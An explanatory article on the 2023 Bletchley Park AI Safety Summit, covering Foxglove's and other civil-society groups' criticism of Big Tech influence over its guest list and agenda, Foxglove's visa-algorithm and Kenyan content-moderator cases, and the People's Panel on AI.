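# Martha Dark, Foxglove and the criticism of Big Tech's influence at the Bletchley AI Safety Summit

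## The summit, Martha Dark and Foxglove

The AI Safety Summit was an international meeting about the dangers of the most advanced artificial intelligence. Rishi Sunak's British government held it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre near London. Ministers and officials came from around the world, along with AI company executives, academics and people from civil society, which includes charities, unions and campaign groups.

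Foxglove, a London non-profit that takes governments and technology companies to court, was among the summit's critics. It thought that Big Tech companies such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had too much say there, and that the agenda neglected the harm AI systems already do to people, for instance through unfair dismissal by algorithm or biased official decisions. Martha Dark co-founded Foxglove and directs it, but the group's known statements on the summit are by Cori Crider, who was then her fellow director. Dark has spoken about technology in general but has no known public statement on the summit.

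### What the summit was about

OpenAI had released ChatGPT almost a year earlier. Reporting from Bletchley for *Time* in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, Perrigo (2023) credited the chatbot's popularity with reviving a once niche concern about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. By then, governments were weighing whether and how to regulate AI. Sunak's ministers wanted to lead that discussion and chose Bletchley for its association with Alan Turing and the birth of modern computing.

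They limited the subject to "frontier AI". *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The systems it covers therefore change as models improve. In late 2023 it meant mainly the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, the examples in the government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (2023). That paper left out powerful but specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The summit's scope was slightly broader, since officials were willing to consider "narrow" AI, built for one task or a small set of them, where it had dangerous capabilities.

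Within that field, the organisers picked two categories of risk. The first was misuse, such as an attacker using a model to help with a biological weapon or a cyber-attack. The second was loss of control over advanced systems whose behaviour departs from human values and intentions. This category included existential risk, although officials did not use that term in the introduction. The organisers left misinformation, bias and discrimination, and the possible mass automation of jobs to each country's domestic policy and to other forums: the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7's Hiroshima process. They said they wanted to avoid duplicating work already under way, and denied that they meant to minimise those problems.

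In the same document, officials defined AI safety much more broadly, as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, including psychological and economic harms to individuals. This matters for the later dispute because it shows that the government limited what this meeting would discuss without claiming that AI safety concerned only frontier AI.

The exclusion was also only partial. In the programme, which the UK government published under the same title, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the first day began with a plenary, followed by four roundtables on risk. Three dealt with misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control. The fourth covered the integration of frontier AI into society, including election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. It was still limited to harm from frontier models, so bias in older, simpler systems would have been off topic.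 Four more roundtables covered what AI developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should each do, and a panel on AI in education closed the day.

On the second day Sunak convened a small group of governments, companies and experts, while Michelle Donelan, his technology secretary, met her foreign counterparts. The ministers' topics included priorities for the years to 2028, faked content in elections, and the uses of AI in health and climate policy, according to the chairs' notes that the UK government released as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The main discussions were private. Officials had planned for around 100 participants to keep the talks focused, but counted about 150. To hear from others, they held preparatory events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, the technology industry's trade association.

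### What came out of it

On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, voiced particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on those who develop such models. They also called fairness, privacy, bias mitigation and human rights critically important. However, the joint programme of work at the end focuses on building a shared scientific understanding of frontier risk and developing national policies in response. The declaration is not binding, and Perrigo reported that officials did not try to agree on enforceable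 limits.

The next day, a smaller group that did not include China reached an agreement on testing. It consisted of ten countries, the European Union, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. In the outcome statement, published by the UK government as *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants accepted that models need testing before and after release, for dangers to national security and public safety and for serious societal harm. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in making sure outsiders carry out such tests. They also planned to build their own testing capacity and to share results where they could do so safely. The companies agreed to support independent evaluation of the next iteration of their models, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley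 Park* (2023).

It is hard to tell how much this added. The statement sets no penalties or deadlines for the companies. Sunak had already announced in June that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, and Perrigo noted that he did not explain how the new agreement differed. Sunak also did not say whether governments would receive the models' weights, the trained numerical values that determine what a model does, or only be able to query the models. A week later, in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Donelan's department described the result as a joint agreement for frontier models "to be tested". That is rather firmer than the statement itself, which mostly acknowledges responsibilities and records plans.

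In a more concrete step, Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, a permanent public body that would test models and do research. Its first aim was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024. Its announced remit was wider than the summit's, ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of control. The government also commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI.

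Participants left the harder questions, listed in the chair's summary, for later summits. Several thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need the force of law. Some suggested that governments might in certain circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, or might test models during training. South Korea was to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France was to host a full one after a year. Both did so, in Seoul and then Paris, though the Paris summit came somewhat late, in February 2025, according to techUK's *AI Safety* page.

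### Martha Dark and the founding of Foxglove

Dark has spent her career building and managing campaign organisations. According to Foxglove's *Martha Dark, Director*, she was head of operations at Reprieve, a human rights charity, and chief operating officer of Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights in Britain. She sits on the boards of EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, and Fair Trials International. At Foxglove she directs campaigns and daily operations, manages resources, and supports casework and investigations.

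Dark founded Foxglove in 2019 with Crider and Rosa Curling. Like Dark, Crider came from Reprieve, where she spent twelve years and led a team representing Guantánamo detainees and survivors of drone strikes. Foxglove's *Cori Crider* page lists her as a director for the organisation's first five years, which include the summit. Curling was a lawyer at the firm Leigh Day. Foxglove is a company without shareholders that exists to benefit a community. Companies House's entry for *FOXGLOVE LEGAL COMMUNITY INTEREST COMPANY* gives its incorporation date as 14 June 2019, and lists Dark as a director from that day and Curling only from March 2021.

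Dark has described Foxglove's work in two interviews, both with organisations that funded it and neither about the summit. In *Q&A with Foxglove’s Martha Dark*, for the philanthropic organisation Luminate, she divided the work into two areas. The first, "algorithmic justice", means making public bodies use data openly, fairly and legally. The second, "platform power", means bringing large technology companies under the rule of law, and includes supporting content moderators, the workers who review disturbing posts for platforms. Foxglove pursues both through investigation, litigation and campaigning, always with partners.

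The three methods depend on one another. People who do not know that an algorithm has judged them cannot contest the judgment, and departments are often unwilling to explain their systems. Dark told the European AI Fund, in *Interview with Martha Dark, Foxglove*, that many early cases against government algorithms began as attempts to get information. The lawyers usually sought judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully. Crider told Novara Media that ministers felt able to ignore freedom of information requests, whereas judicial review required them to disclose evidence. Foxglove can then use what the lawyers learn in a public campaign. In 2020 it backed a student, Curtis Parfitt-Ford, in a legal challenge to an algorithm that was to set A-level grades after the pandemic had stopped exams. It combined the challenge with a petition that drew hundreds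 of thousands of signatures, and the government dropped the algorithm.

Foxglove has a better record against the state than against companies, as Dark has acknowledged. She told Luminate that Foxglove had yet to lose a case against the government over a discriminatory algorithm, but that reining in Big Tech was harder and would take political action and a mass movement as well as law. Foxglove's own list of results, *Our impact and success*, also includes defeats. With the news site openDemocracy, for example, Foxglove forced ministers to disclose secret pandemic contracts between technology firms and the health service, but it could not stop Palantir, an American data company, from later winning a £330 million contract for health data software.

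### The visa algorithm

According to *Martha Dark*, a conference biography from Response-ability.tech, Foxglove's first legal case concerned a Home Office "streaming tool" that sorted UK visa applications. The tool had been in use since 2015. Dark told the European AI Fund that "nobody even knew" of it until 2019. This is a slight overstatement, because the government's immigration inspector had written about it in a 2017 report. In the terms later used at the summit, the tool was a narrow system with one administrative task, not frontier AI.

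The tool gave each application a red, amber or green rating. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), caseworkers were expected to spend more time on a red application and had to justify approving it to a more senior officer. About 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59% of red ones. The Home Office never disclosed the full set of factors or their weights, but it admitted that nationality was one of them. It kept a list of "suspect" nationalities, and applicants who held one automatically received a red rating.

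Countries got onto the list partly because of "adverse events" associated with their citizens, such as overstaying a visa or having an application refused. This created a loop, because officials refused red applications more often, and those refusals counted against the nationality and kept it on the list, so the next applicant was also rated red. The blog compares this to reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions, but a fixed rule and a regularly updated table of refusals would be enough to produce the loop.

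The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, brought the claim in June 2020 with Foxglove's support. Curling, then still at Leigh Day, was one of the two lawyers who instructed the barristers, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). The main argument was direct race discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, which treats nationality as part of race. The Home Office had a partial answer, since the Act lets ministers authorise closer scrutiny of particular nationalities. The claimants replied that the authorisation covered only scrutiny, while in practice the ratings also influenced decisions, because a caseworker who sees a red rating tends to give more weight to evidence against the applicant.

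They relied here on the gap in success rates and on the inspector's description of the system as a "de facto decision-making tool". The inspector's finding is better evidence that the colours influenced decisions, because a large gap would also appear if the tool had simply been good at picking out weak applications. The claimants also argued that the feedback loop made the system irrational, a separate ground for judicial review, since it rated people as risky partly because it had done so before. They also complained that the Home Office had not carried out the data protection assessment required by law.

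No judge ruled on these points. In early August 2020, government lawyers wrote that the home secretary, Priti Patel, would suspend the tool from 7 August while her department redesigned the process. *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* (Trendall, 2020) quotes the letter at length. Patel did not accept the allegations but promised to consider them, including those about unconscious bias and the use of nationality. In the meantime, officials would sort most applications by personal attributes such as previous travel, and would ignore nationality. The lawyers added that the department had already stopped using the tool for many types of visa, and that the fall in applications during the pandemic made this a convenient time to redesign it.

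Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* presented the outcome as the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm. That is fair in practical terms, because the claimants had asked for the tool to be stopped, and the Home Office stopped using it within about two months of the claim. But the settlement set no legal precedent and left open whether the Home Office had broken the law.

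## What Foxglove objected to

Crider, one of Foxglove's directors, spoke for the group about the summit. Dark's interviews and articles are about other subjects, but they help explain the distrust of technology companies behind Crider's objections.

Crider made her main statement on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, for a rival event called the People's Summit for AI Safety. A coalition led by The Citizens, a not-for-profit journalism group, organised it as a public livestream. The Citizens' *The People's AI Summit* lists eight speakers, including Crider; Amba Kak, who ran the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry; Deb Raji, a computer scientist who audits algorithms for bias; and Gale Anne Hurd, the producer of *The Terminator*. The organisers also used AI to make online adverts accusing Sunak of letting the platforms set the agenda, and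 aimed them at Bletchley Park.

### Monopoly as a cause of harm

Crider's main complaint was that the summit had left out monopoly. Her contribution to the event's press release, The Citizens' *AI Experts, Civil Society, Advocates and Tech Leaders*, began with Molly Russell, a British teenager who died by suicide. A coroner found in 2022 that toxic posts on Instagram contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". Crider counted this as a harm from AI because Instagram's algorithm had shown Russell those posts. Meta, which owns Instagram, said it would change, but days before the People's Summit, more than 40 American states announced they were suing the company for endangering young people.

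Crider blamed a lack of competition. Someone who cuts a hand on a badly made can opener will probably buy another brand next time, but an Instagram user who sees a picture of self-harm has few other places to go, because Meta and a handful of other giants own all the big platforms. So the platforms keep their users and make such large profits that they can ignore fines and threats from competition regulators. On this account, monopoly is one cause of AI harm, and a government that wants safer AI should give its regulators power over the biggest companies.

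A bill to do that was already going through Parliament. The Digital Markets Bill, which became law in 2024, would let the competition regulator set rules of conduct for the most powerful digital firms. Crider said the companies' lobbyists were "working overtime" to weaken it. She wanted Sunak to get it through intact instead of "rabbiting on about killer robots".

The argument is weakest in its step from competition to safety. A rival to Instagram that also depended on advertising would have the same reason to keep a teenager scrolling. The can opener comparison also assumes that customers notice the injury and blame the product, which a depressed teenager may not do. More choice would help families who want a safer service, if somebody offers one, but rules about what platforms may show to children look like a more direct remedy. Parliament had made some in the Online Safety Act, which became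 law four days before Crider's statement.

Her argument about fines was stronger. If a platform is unlikely to lose its users, most of the remaining pressure has to come from the state, and a fine deters only if it costs the company more than the conduct earns. Larger fines might do that without any change in the market, though. Crider also pointed out that some countries' GDP is smaller than the annual turnover of Amazon, Google or Meta, which is true, but not of Britain.

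Crider objected to the summit's choice of subject, so the organisers would not have answered her by saying that Instagram's recommendation system was narrow AI and therefore outside that subject.

In a second statement, which The Citizens published on the campaign's page, she complained that "not a single regulator" was at the summit, a claim that can be checked against the guest list. This mattered to her because regulators make companies comply, and without them she expected a "talking shop". Sunak had explained why he was holding back in a speech on 26 October, which Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* quotes. He asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand, and said that it was first building the capacity to test models, with £100 million for a taskforce. That is a reasonable case for waiting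 with frontier models, but a much weaker one for recommendation algorithms, which had been in use for years.

Other participants in the People's Summit wanted more than competition. Their platform had four demands:

- competition that would break up monopolies in AI
- regulation that puts privacy and safety first
- aggressive oversight to prevent discrimination
- emergency measures by the platforms against election disinformation made with AI

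The demand about elections is a little inconsistent with the others, because it relies on companies whose good faith the organisers doubted. Clara Maguire, the director of The Citizens, said that getting big technology firms to act would take "a stick and not a carrot", and rejected giving them a forum to report to world leaders on voluntary commitments. Carsten Jung, an economist at the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, called for a strong supervisory hub for AI. His institute's paper proposed a specialist agency with access to the most important AI infrastructure. The new AI Safety Institute partly fulfilled this proposal, but it depended on the companies' cooperation.

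### Dark on specialists and hidden workers

Foxglove was already suspicious of closed expert discussions before the summit. Introducing its 2022 interview with Dark, the European AI Fund wrote that Foxglove wanted to undermine the "myth" that only programmers and data scientists have a say in AI. Dark argued that governments and companies use algorithms to help decide who gets a visa, a university place or a job, and often develop them behind closed doors. She wanted governments and companies to develop these algorithms openly and consult the communities they would affect.

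Her current example was a Department for Work and Pensions algorithm. Foxglove was supporting a challenge to the system by the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People, which argued that it singled out disabled people for fraud investigations. Dark said the department had repeatedly refused to give more information about how the algorithm worked. She welcomed a new Cabinet Office standard for disclosing government algorithms, although departments did not yet have to follow it.

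This is a good argument about systems like the visa tool. A statistician can measure how often officials refuse applicants with a red rating, but whether the state may rate people by nationality is a question of law and politics. The argument applies less easily to Bletchley, where one topic was whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Specialists have to find that out, but once they have, people with no special knowledge of programming can have a view on how much of the risk to accept or who should pay to reduce it.

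Dark's other theme is labour. In a 2023 article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, she and Catherine Bracy, who leads the American campaign group TechEquity Collaborative, wrote that Big Tech presents AI as a cure for its problems while a "hidden army" of people keeps its platforms running. Facebook would not say how many content moderators it used, but reports suggested about 15,000, most employed by outsourcing companies. Other workers tag content or interact with language models for pennies a task. TechEquity had found that subcontracted tech workers earned 75 cents for every dollar paid to direct employees, often without health insurance or paid leave.

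Non-disclosure agreements help to keep these workers hidden. Dark told the European AI Fund that Facebook's moderators had to sign agreements meant to stop them from discussing the work even with their families. She, Crider and Curling had believed since 2019 that organised tech workers could limit the platforms' power. Foxglove's *Areas of Work* therefore covers both breaking up the largest companies and supporting moderators who want to form unions.

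### The Nairobi moderators

In March 2019 Daniel Motaung, a South African graduate, moved to Nairobi for what he believed was a job in IT administration. His employer was Samasource, now Sama, a San Francisco company that provided most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa, according to *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023). Dark and Bracy write that Motaung instead spent nine hours a day judging Facebook posts for roughly $1.50 an hour. The first video he remembers was a livestream of a beheading, and he developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Several months into the job he began organising more than 100 colleagues into a union, and Sama fired him. In 2022 he sued Sama and Meta in Kenya, with Mercy Mutemi as his lawyer and Foxglove's support.

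Meta's decision in January 2023 to close the moderation hub that Sama ran left more than 200 people without jobs and many without work permits, according to Conflict of Laws, a legal blog. In March, 183 moderators brought a second, larger case. They said that Meta was only switching contractors, from Sama to the Luxembourg company Majorel, and that it had told Majorel not to hire them. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported that across the two cases the workers accuse Meta and its partners of human trafficking, unfair dismissal, union busting, poor working conditions and violations of privacy and dignity.

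Some of the claimants told the Associated Press that they earned 60,000 Kenyan shillings a month, or $414, for watching horrific material eight hours a day, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. For a five-day week, that is about $2.40 an hour, well above the figure that Dark and Bracy gave for Motaung. The two figures may be for different years or jobs. The claimants also said that Sama did little to ensure they received professional counselling.

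Meta's main defence is that Kenyan courts have no authority over it because it is not based there, and that it does not directly employ the moderators. It has also said that it requires its partners to provide industry-leading conditions, according to a Reuters report on MyJoyOnline. That requirement is slightly awkward for its defence, because a company that sets the conditions at its contractors has some control over the work, and control is one factor courts commonly consider when deciding who the employer is. Sama has also defended its employment practices.

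Judges have so far mostly rejected the argument about authority. A timeline by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit that tracks companies' conduct, shows that the Employment and Labour Relations Court refused to dismiss Motaung's case in February 2023. That June, the court made an interim ruling that Facebook was the moderators' "true employer", which Dark and Bracy called a major victory. Meta and the larger group of moderators agreed to mediation in August, but it did not end the dispute. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in both cases. Dark accused the company of "legal tricks to delay the case". However, DW's *Kenya* reported that a judge had found Meta not in contempt of court, though the moderators could amend that complaint.

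None of those rulings decided whether Meta or Sama broke the law in how they treated the moderators. The labour court was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026, but postponed the rulings. On 27 April, Ground News' *Kenya* (2026) carried an allAfrica report that the court had ruled in favour of 187 former moderators in a case over alleged labour rights violations. It is unclear whether this settled the companies' liability or only a preliminary point.

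The wider dispute continues. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that another 30 former moderators have sued for 3.6 billion shillings. One of them accuses Meta and Sama of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who do not comply. In November 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) was still covering the question of who should answer for the damage. Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because it had lost a contract with Meta and had failed to persuade the company to stay, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Lawsuits can do only so much for such workers, because a court can compensate them for how a company treated them but would find it much harder to make the company keep its business in Nairobi.

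Most of this work was for social media, which the summit did not cover. But Hellerstein wrote three weeks before Bletchley that ChatGPT's moderators made the same complaints as those for Meta and TikTok. ChatGPT ran on a frontier model, so harm to its moderators was a present harm from frontier AI, and it fit neither of the organisers' two categories of risk.

### The open letter

On the same day as the People's Summit, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak. Its coordinators were the TUC (the federation of British trade unions), Connected by Data (which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI) and Open Rights Group, where Dark had once worked. Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO signed. So did some people who had advised the government, including Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair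 of its AI Council.

Foxglove does not appear in the lists of signatories in the coordinators' press releases or in Computer Weekly's longer selection. These lists are partial, so Foxglove could have signed, but there is no good basis for saying that it did.

The signatories called the summit a closed-door event that focused on speculation about "remote" existential risks. They pointed out that the companies building frontier AI were also trying to shape the rules for it. Their examples of harm were employers firing people by algorithm, lenders profiling applicants by identity or postcode, authoritarian biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing. They added that a few big companies were squeezing out small businesses and artists. The letter has no figures or named cases, so it is better evidence of what the signatories wanted the summit to discuss than of how common these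 harms were. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group went further in the group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, saying that British public bodies were already exposing people to error and bias "on a massive scale".

The signatories demanded that a wide range of experts, and the communities most exposed to harm, have a powerful say and an "equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work after it. They did not explain what "equal" meant. It could mean more invitations, or a share in choosing the agenda, which is a much larger demand. They also argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones. This is plausible for some measures, such as giving regulators the power to inspect AI systems, but work on unfair dismissal would do little to show whether a model can help with a cyber-attack.

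Some descriptions of the letter are stronger than its text. Computer Weekly reported that, according to the letter, affected workers and communities had no representation at all. The signatories wrote that the summit marginalised these groups and that civil society's involvement was "selective and limited".

### Guests, risks and corporate power

The critics often combined three complaints: that Sunak had invited the wrong people, that he had chosen the wrong risks, and that a few companies had too much power. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, the summit could have brought together union officials to discuss biological weapons, or AI executives to discuss only biased loan decisions, without necessarily doing anything about monopoly.

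ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group that signed the letter, focused on the guest list, which it called "far from inclusive". It objected that only a very few selected people from civil society would take part in the main discussions. Inviting more of them is the obvious remedy, but it would not guarantee them influence.

Amnesty International was more concerned about the choice of risks. Damini Satija, who headed its work on algorithms, noted that Sunak had just promoted AI as a way to catch benefit fraudsters without mentioning research on discrimination by such systems. Foxglove had helped disabled people in Manchester challenge this use of algorithms. Satija thought that an agenda built around speculative dangers favoured the industry. In his speech of 26 October, Sunak defended the focus on existential risk by saying that people need not lose sleep over it yet, but that governments should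 prepare because the consequences would be so serious. That justifies some attention to existential risk but does not explain why older systems had to be left to other meetings.

Crider belongs mainly with the critics of corporate power, as does *Rishi Sunak’s AI plan has no teeth*, a Guardian opinion article that the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute republished. The article treats silence on dominant companies as the summit's biggest failure, and as a direct result of bias in the choice of guests and topics. This is close to a charge of regulatory capture, in which rules meant to restrain companies come to serve them.

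Crider's example was about social media, so it left open how monopoly mattered to frontier AI. Kak explained the connection on the second day of the official summit. She had also been billed to speak at the People's Summit. She said developers were building ever larger models in the belief that scale brings capability, which increased demand for resources that few companies control. Nvidia had a near monopoly on chips, Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated cloud computing, and the large technology firms held valuable private data. If she was right, more seats for charities and unions would not have solved the problem alone. Her presence also complicates the charge of capture, since the organisers had given a prominent critic of the companies a place to speak. To substantiate that charge, the critics would need evidence that the companies had steered the summit's agenda or results, not just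 that they attended.

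## Who was invited, and how much influence the companies had

The complaint about guests is the easiest to check, because the UK government published a list of confirmed attendees, last updated on 31 October 2023, the day before the summit. The list has 120 entries, not counting the UK, which hosted.

| Category | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | 38% |
| Industry and related organisations | 40 | 33% |
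| Governments | 27 | 23% |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | 6% |

Industry had 40 entries, a third of the total and slightly fewer than academia and civil society. *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees*, an article by the British technology news site UKTN, counts 34 technology companies among the 40. The rest included trade bodies such as techUK. Half of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States. UKTN classed 18 of the companies as large, established firms, including Google and Meta. Most of the other 16 were growing firms, older and bigger than start-ups, and the rest were start-ups.

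The figure for academia and civil society makes the organisers look slightly more inclusive than they were. Seventeen of the 46 entries are universities or parts of universities, and Oxford appears three times. Two others are the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a state research funder, and the research arm of Cohere, a company also listed under industry. But the organisers invited some of the industry's best-known critics, including the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI.

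The list includes no trade union, British regulator or group that represents affected workers. Foxglove is also absent, but the list does include Palantir, whose health service work Foxglove had challenged. Crider's complaint that "not a single regulator" was there is right about British regulators such as the Information Commissioner. It is slightly too strong as a general claim, because the European Commission, which enforces competition law against Big Tech, attended.

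Scale AI, which sells data labelled by contractors, had a place at the summit, but no organisation of data labellers did. Chinasa Okolo, who attended as a fellow of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, noticed their absence. In Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*, she said the main conversations left out the harm AI does to these workers, who were "arguably the most essential to AI development".

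The list of organisations does not give the size of each delegation, though with about 150 people attending, most can have sent only one or two. The roundtables were private, so outsiders cannot tell how participants divided the speaking time.

Access was much narrower on the second day. On the first, companies, officials, academics and campaigners sat together at the roundtables. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, later told MPs that the second day had a separate invitation list. It included nine developers: the seven that had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, plus Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. (The published agreement has ten names because it lists Google DeepMind separately from Google.) The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) reported that Sunak planned one session with senior representatives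 of governments and international bodies, and another with the companies, academia and civil society about testing models.

Most of the technology companies on the guest list were not included in the session on testing. The companies that were included had the most at stake, and few people were there to contradict them. Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, called herself "one of woefully few civil society voices" in the room.

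### The organisers' defence

Clifford had defended the guest list on X a month before the summit. He wrote that Bletchley Park was small and that the organisers would split the 100 or so places roughly between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reports that many start-ups and investors had wanted to come. Clifford thought that a summit on frontier risk should include the companies building the most powerful models, and he denied that this would help them "pull up the drawbridge". In posts quoted by Tech Monitor, he wrote that companies with potentially dangerous systems should face greater scrutiny and that those with a narrower focus should be free to innovate.

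Officials can hardly question OpenAI about its testing if OpenAI is not there, and some questioning seems to have happened. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, told Computer Weekly that the companies at the closed roundtables admitted they did not know exactly what their products were doing. She compared their safety policies to "school kids marking their own homework", and said many of the researchers, campaigners and officials present had told the companies this was not good enough. But she also wanted more trade unions, workers and "ordinary people" at future summits.

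Clifford's argument better explains why nine developers attended than why 34 technology companies did. Nvidia made the chips, and Alibaba and Tencent built large models in China, so they had good reasons to attend. But Sony, Salesforce and Helsing, a German defence start-up, did not build the most powerful models, and if the organisers had room for them, they also had room for a union federation.

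Ciaran Martin, a professor at Oxford, defended the summit in more general terms in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), arguing that the alternative was no summit at all, not a better one. That may be true of the event as a whole, but it does little to justify the guest list, since inviting a few union officials was very unlikely to keep China away.

The government also answered that it had listened to people before the summit. Donelan met a cross-section of civil society groups, according to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In a later summary, it counted 24 preparatory events, most attended by a minister, and said it had engaged with hundreds of people and organisations. Its six partners, none of them a union or a campaign group, were the four bodies that hosted the main discussions, the Founders Forum (a network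 for entrepreneurs) and the British Standards Institution.

Ministers published the summit's five objectives on 4 September, as this consultation was getting under way, so participants could comment on the summit's subject but had not chosen it. To their credit, officials recorded some awkward opinions, including a warning from at least one participant that complicated rules could favour tech giants over start-ups and turn Britain into "a place of regulatory capture".

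The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) records a hearing on 8 November in which Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, told Emran Mian, a senior official in Donelan's department, that some organisations had felt left out. Mian replied that reporters had "massively oversold" the division between civil society groups worried about present harms and companies worried about existential risk. He said the groups on the guest list did not all belong to one camp, which was true, but Butler had asked about the organisations that were not on it.

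Clifford said the summit's approach was the opposite of regulatory capture, because large developers, not small firms, would have to open their models to testing. This is a fair reply to the fear that big companies will get rules too expensive for their smaller rivals. It does not address the fear that they will get hardly any rules, which was closer to Kak's concern. Clifford also had an interest as the head of Entrepreneur First, which invests in new technology companies. That gave him a reason to protect start-ups from regulation, though no obvious reason to favour Google.

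### Critics inside the summit

On 1 November, seven organisations and five individuals attending the summit signed a joint statement, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). They wanted governments to enforce existing laws against the harms of AI already in use, and to pass new ones that would:

- require independent testing at every stage of a system's development and use
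- give people redress, and make somebody liable, when things go wrong
- let regulators impose sanctions

They also wanted research for policymakers to be independent of industry, and they wanted regulators and researchers to set the terms on which evaluators get access. These proposals were more specific than the open letter's and directly relevant to the testing agreement Sunak announced the next day, under which companies negotiated access themselves.

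The signatories came from about a quarter of the organisations listed under academia and civil society, so they cannot represent that whole group. They acknowledged that theirs were the views of "a limited few", because the organisers had invited only a small subset of civil society, and said that governments needed to hear more from outside the global north. One signatory was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works mainly on extreme risks. Its signature supports Mian's claim that the two camps were less separate than they looked. It also means that people who thought existential risk a distraction were not the only ones dissatisfied with the summit.

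Another signatory, Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, told Scientific American that policymaking should not be "an opportunity for capture by companies". The guest list also included the Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers had set up to police themselves. The magazine pointed out that the summit's term "frontier AI" echoed the Forum's name, though a shared word is weak evidence of control.

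*Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) goes further, partly attributing the turn towards catastrophic risk after ChatGPT to American technology companies' growing influence over the agenda. It treats this influence as a benefit because rules are unlikely to work without the companies' support. Needing their support is a good reason to consult them about rules, but it does little to justify letting them choose the subject. Because the paper describes a shift in the whole debate, it doesn't establish whether any company changed the programme at Bletchley.

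Kak had the best opportunity to make the case to the people concerned, since she addressed government leaders and AI executives together. Besides making the argument about chips and cloud computing, she warned that dependence on a few companies created single points of failure, a danger financial regulators had also raised. She thought the discussion could benefit from many perspectives but that people representing the public should lead it, because companies had a direct conflict of interest.

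### The People's Panel

A small experiment in London that week suggests what public participation could have looked like. Connected by Data, one of the open letter's coordinators, organised a People's Panel on AI to follow the AI Fringe, a programme of public events around the summit. According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* (2023), the Sortition Foundation, which selects people by lottery, was to choose 12 representative members of the public. Eleven people from across England took part. The panel's supporters included the Mozilla Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, according to *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023) by Hopkins Van Mil, the firm that facilitated the discussions.

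Over four days the panel went to Fringe events, talked to experts, discussed their own experiences and followed the news from Bletchley. On 3 November they presented seven recommendations, as described by Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*:

- a global governing body of citizens, impartial experts and governments, including the global south
- a British system in which experts and others supply evidence and citizens help to make the decisions
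- more public awareness of AI's risks and opportunities, from the classroom to the workplace
- training to help people work alongside AI, perhaps with a fund that employers pay into
- a continuing national conversation, with the panel kept in being
- inclusive collaboration on how AI should fit into human life
- transparency at all times, for instance through a "black box" recorder for models, which developers would open when something went wrong

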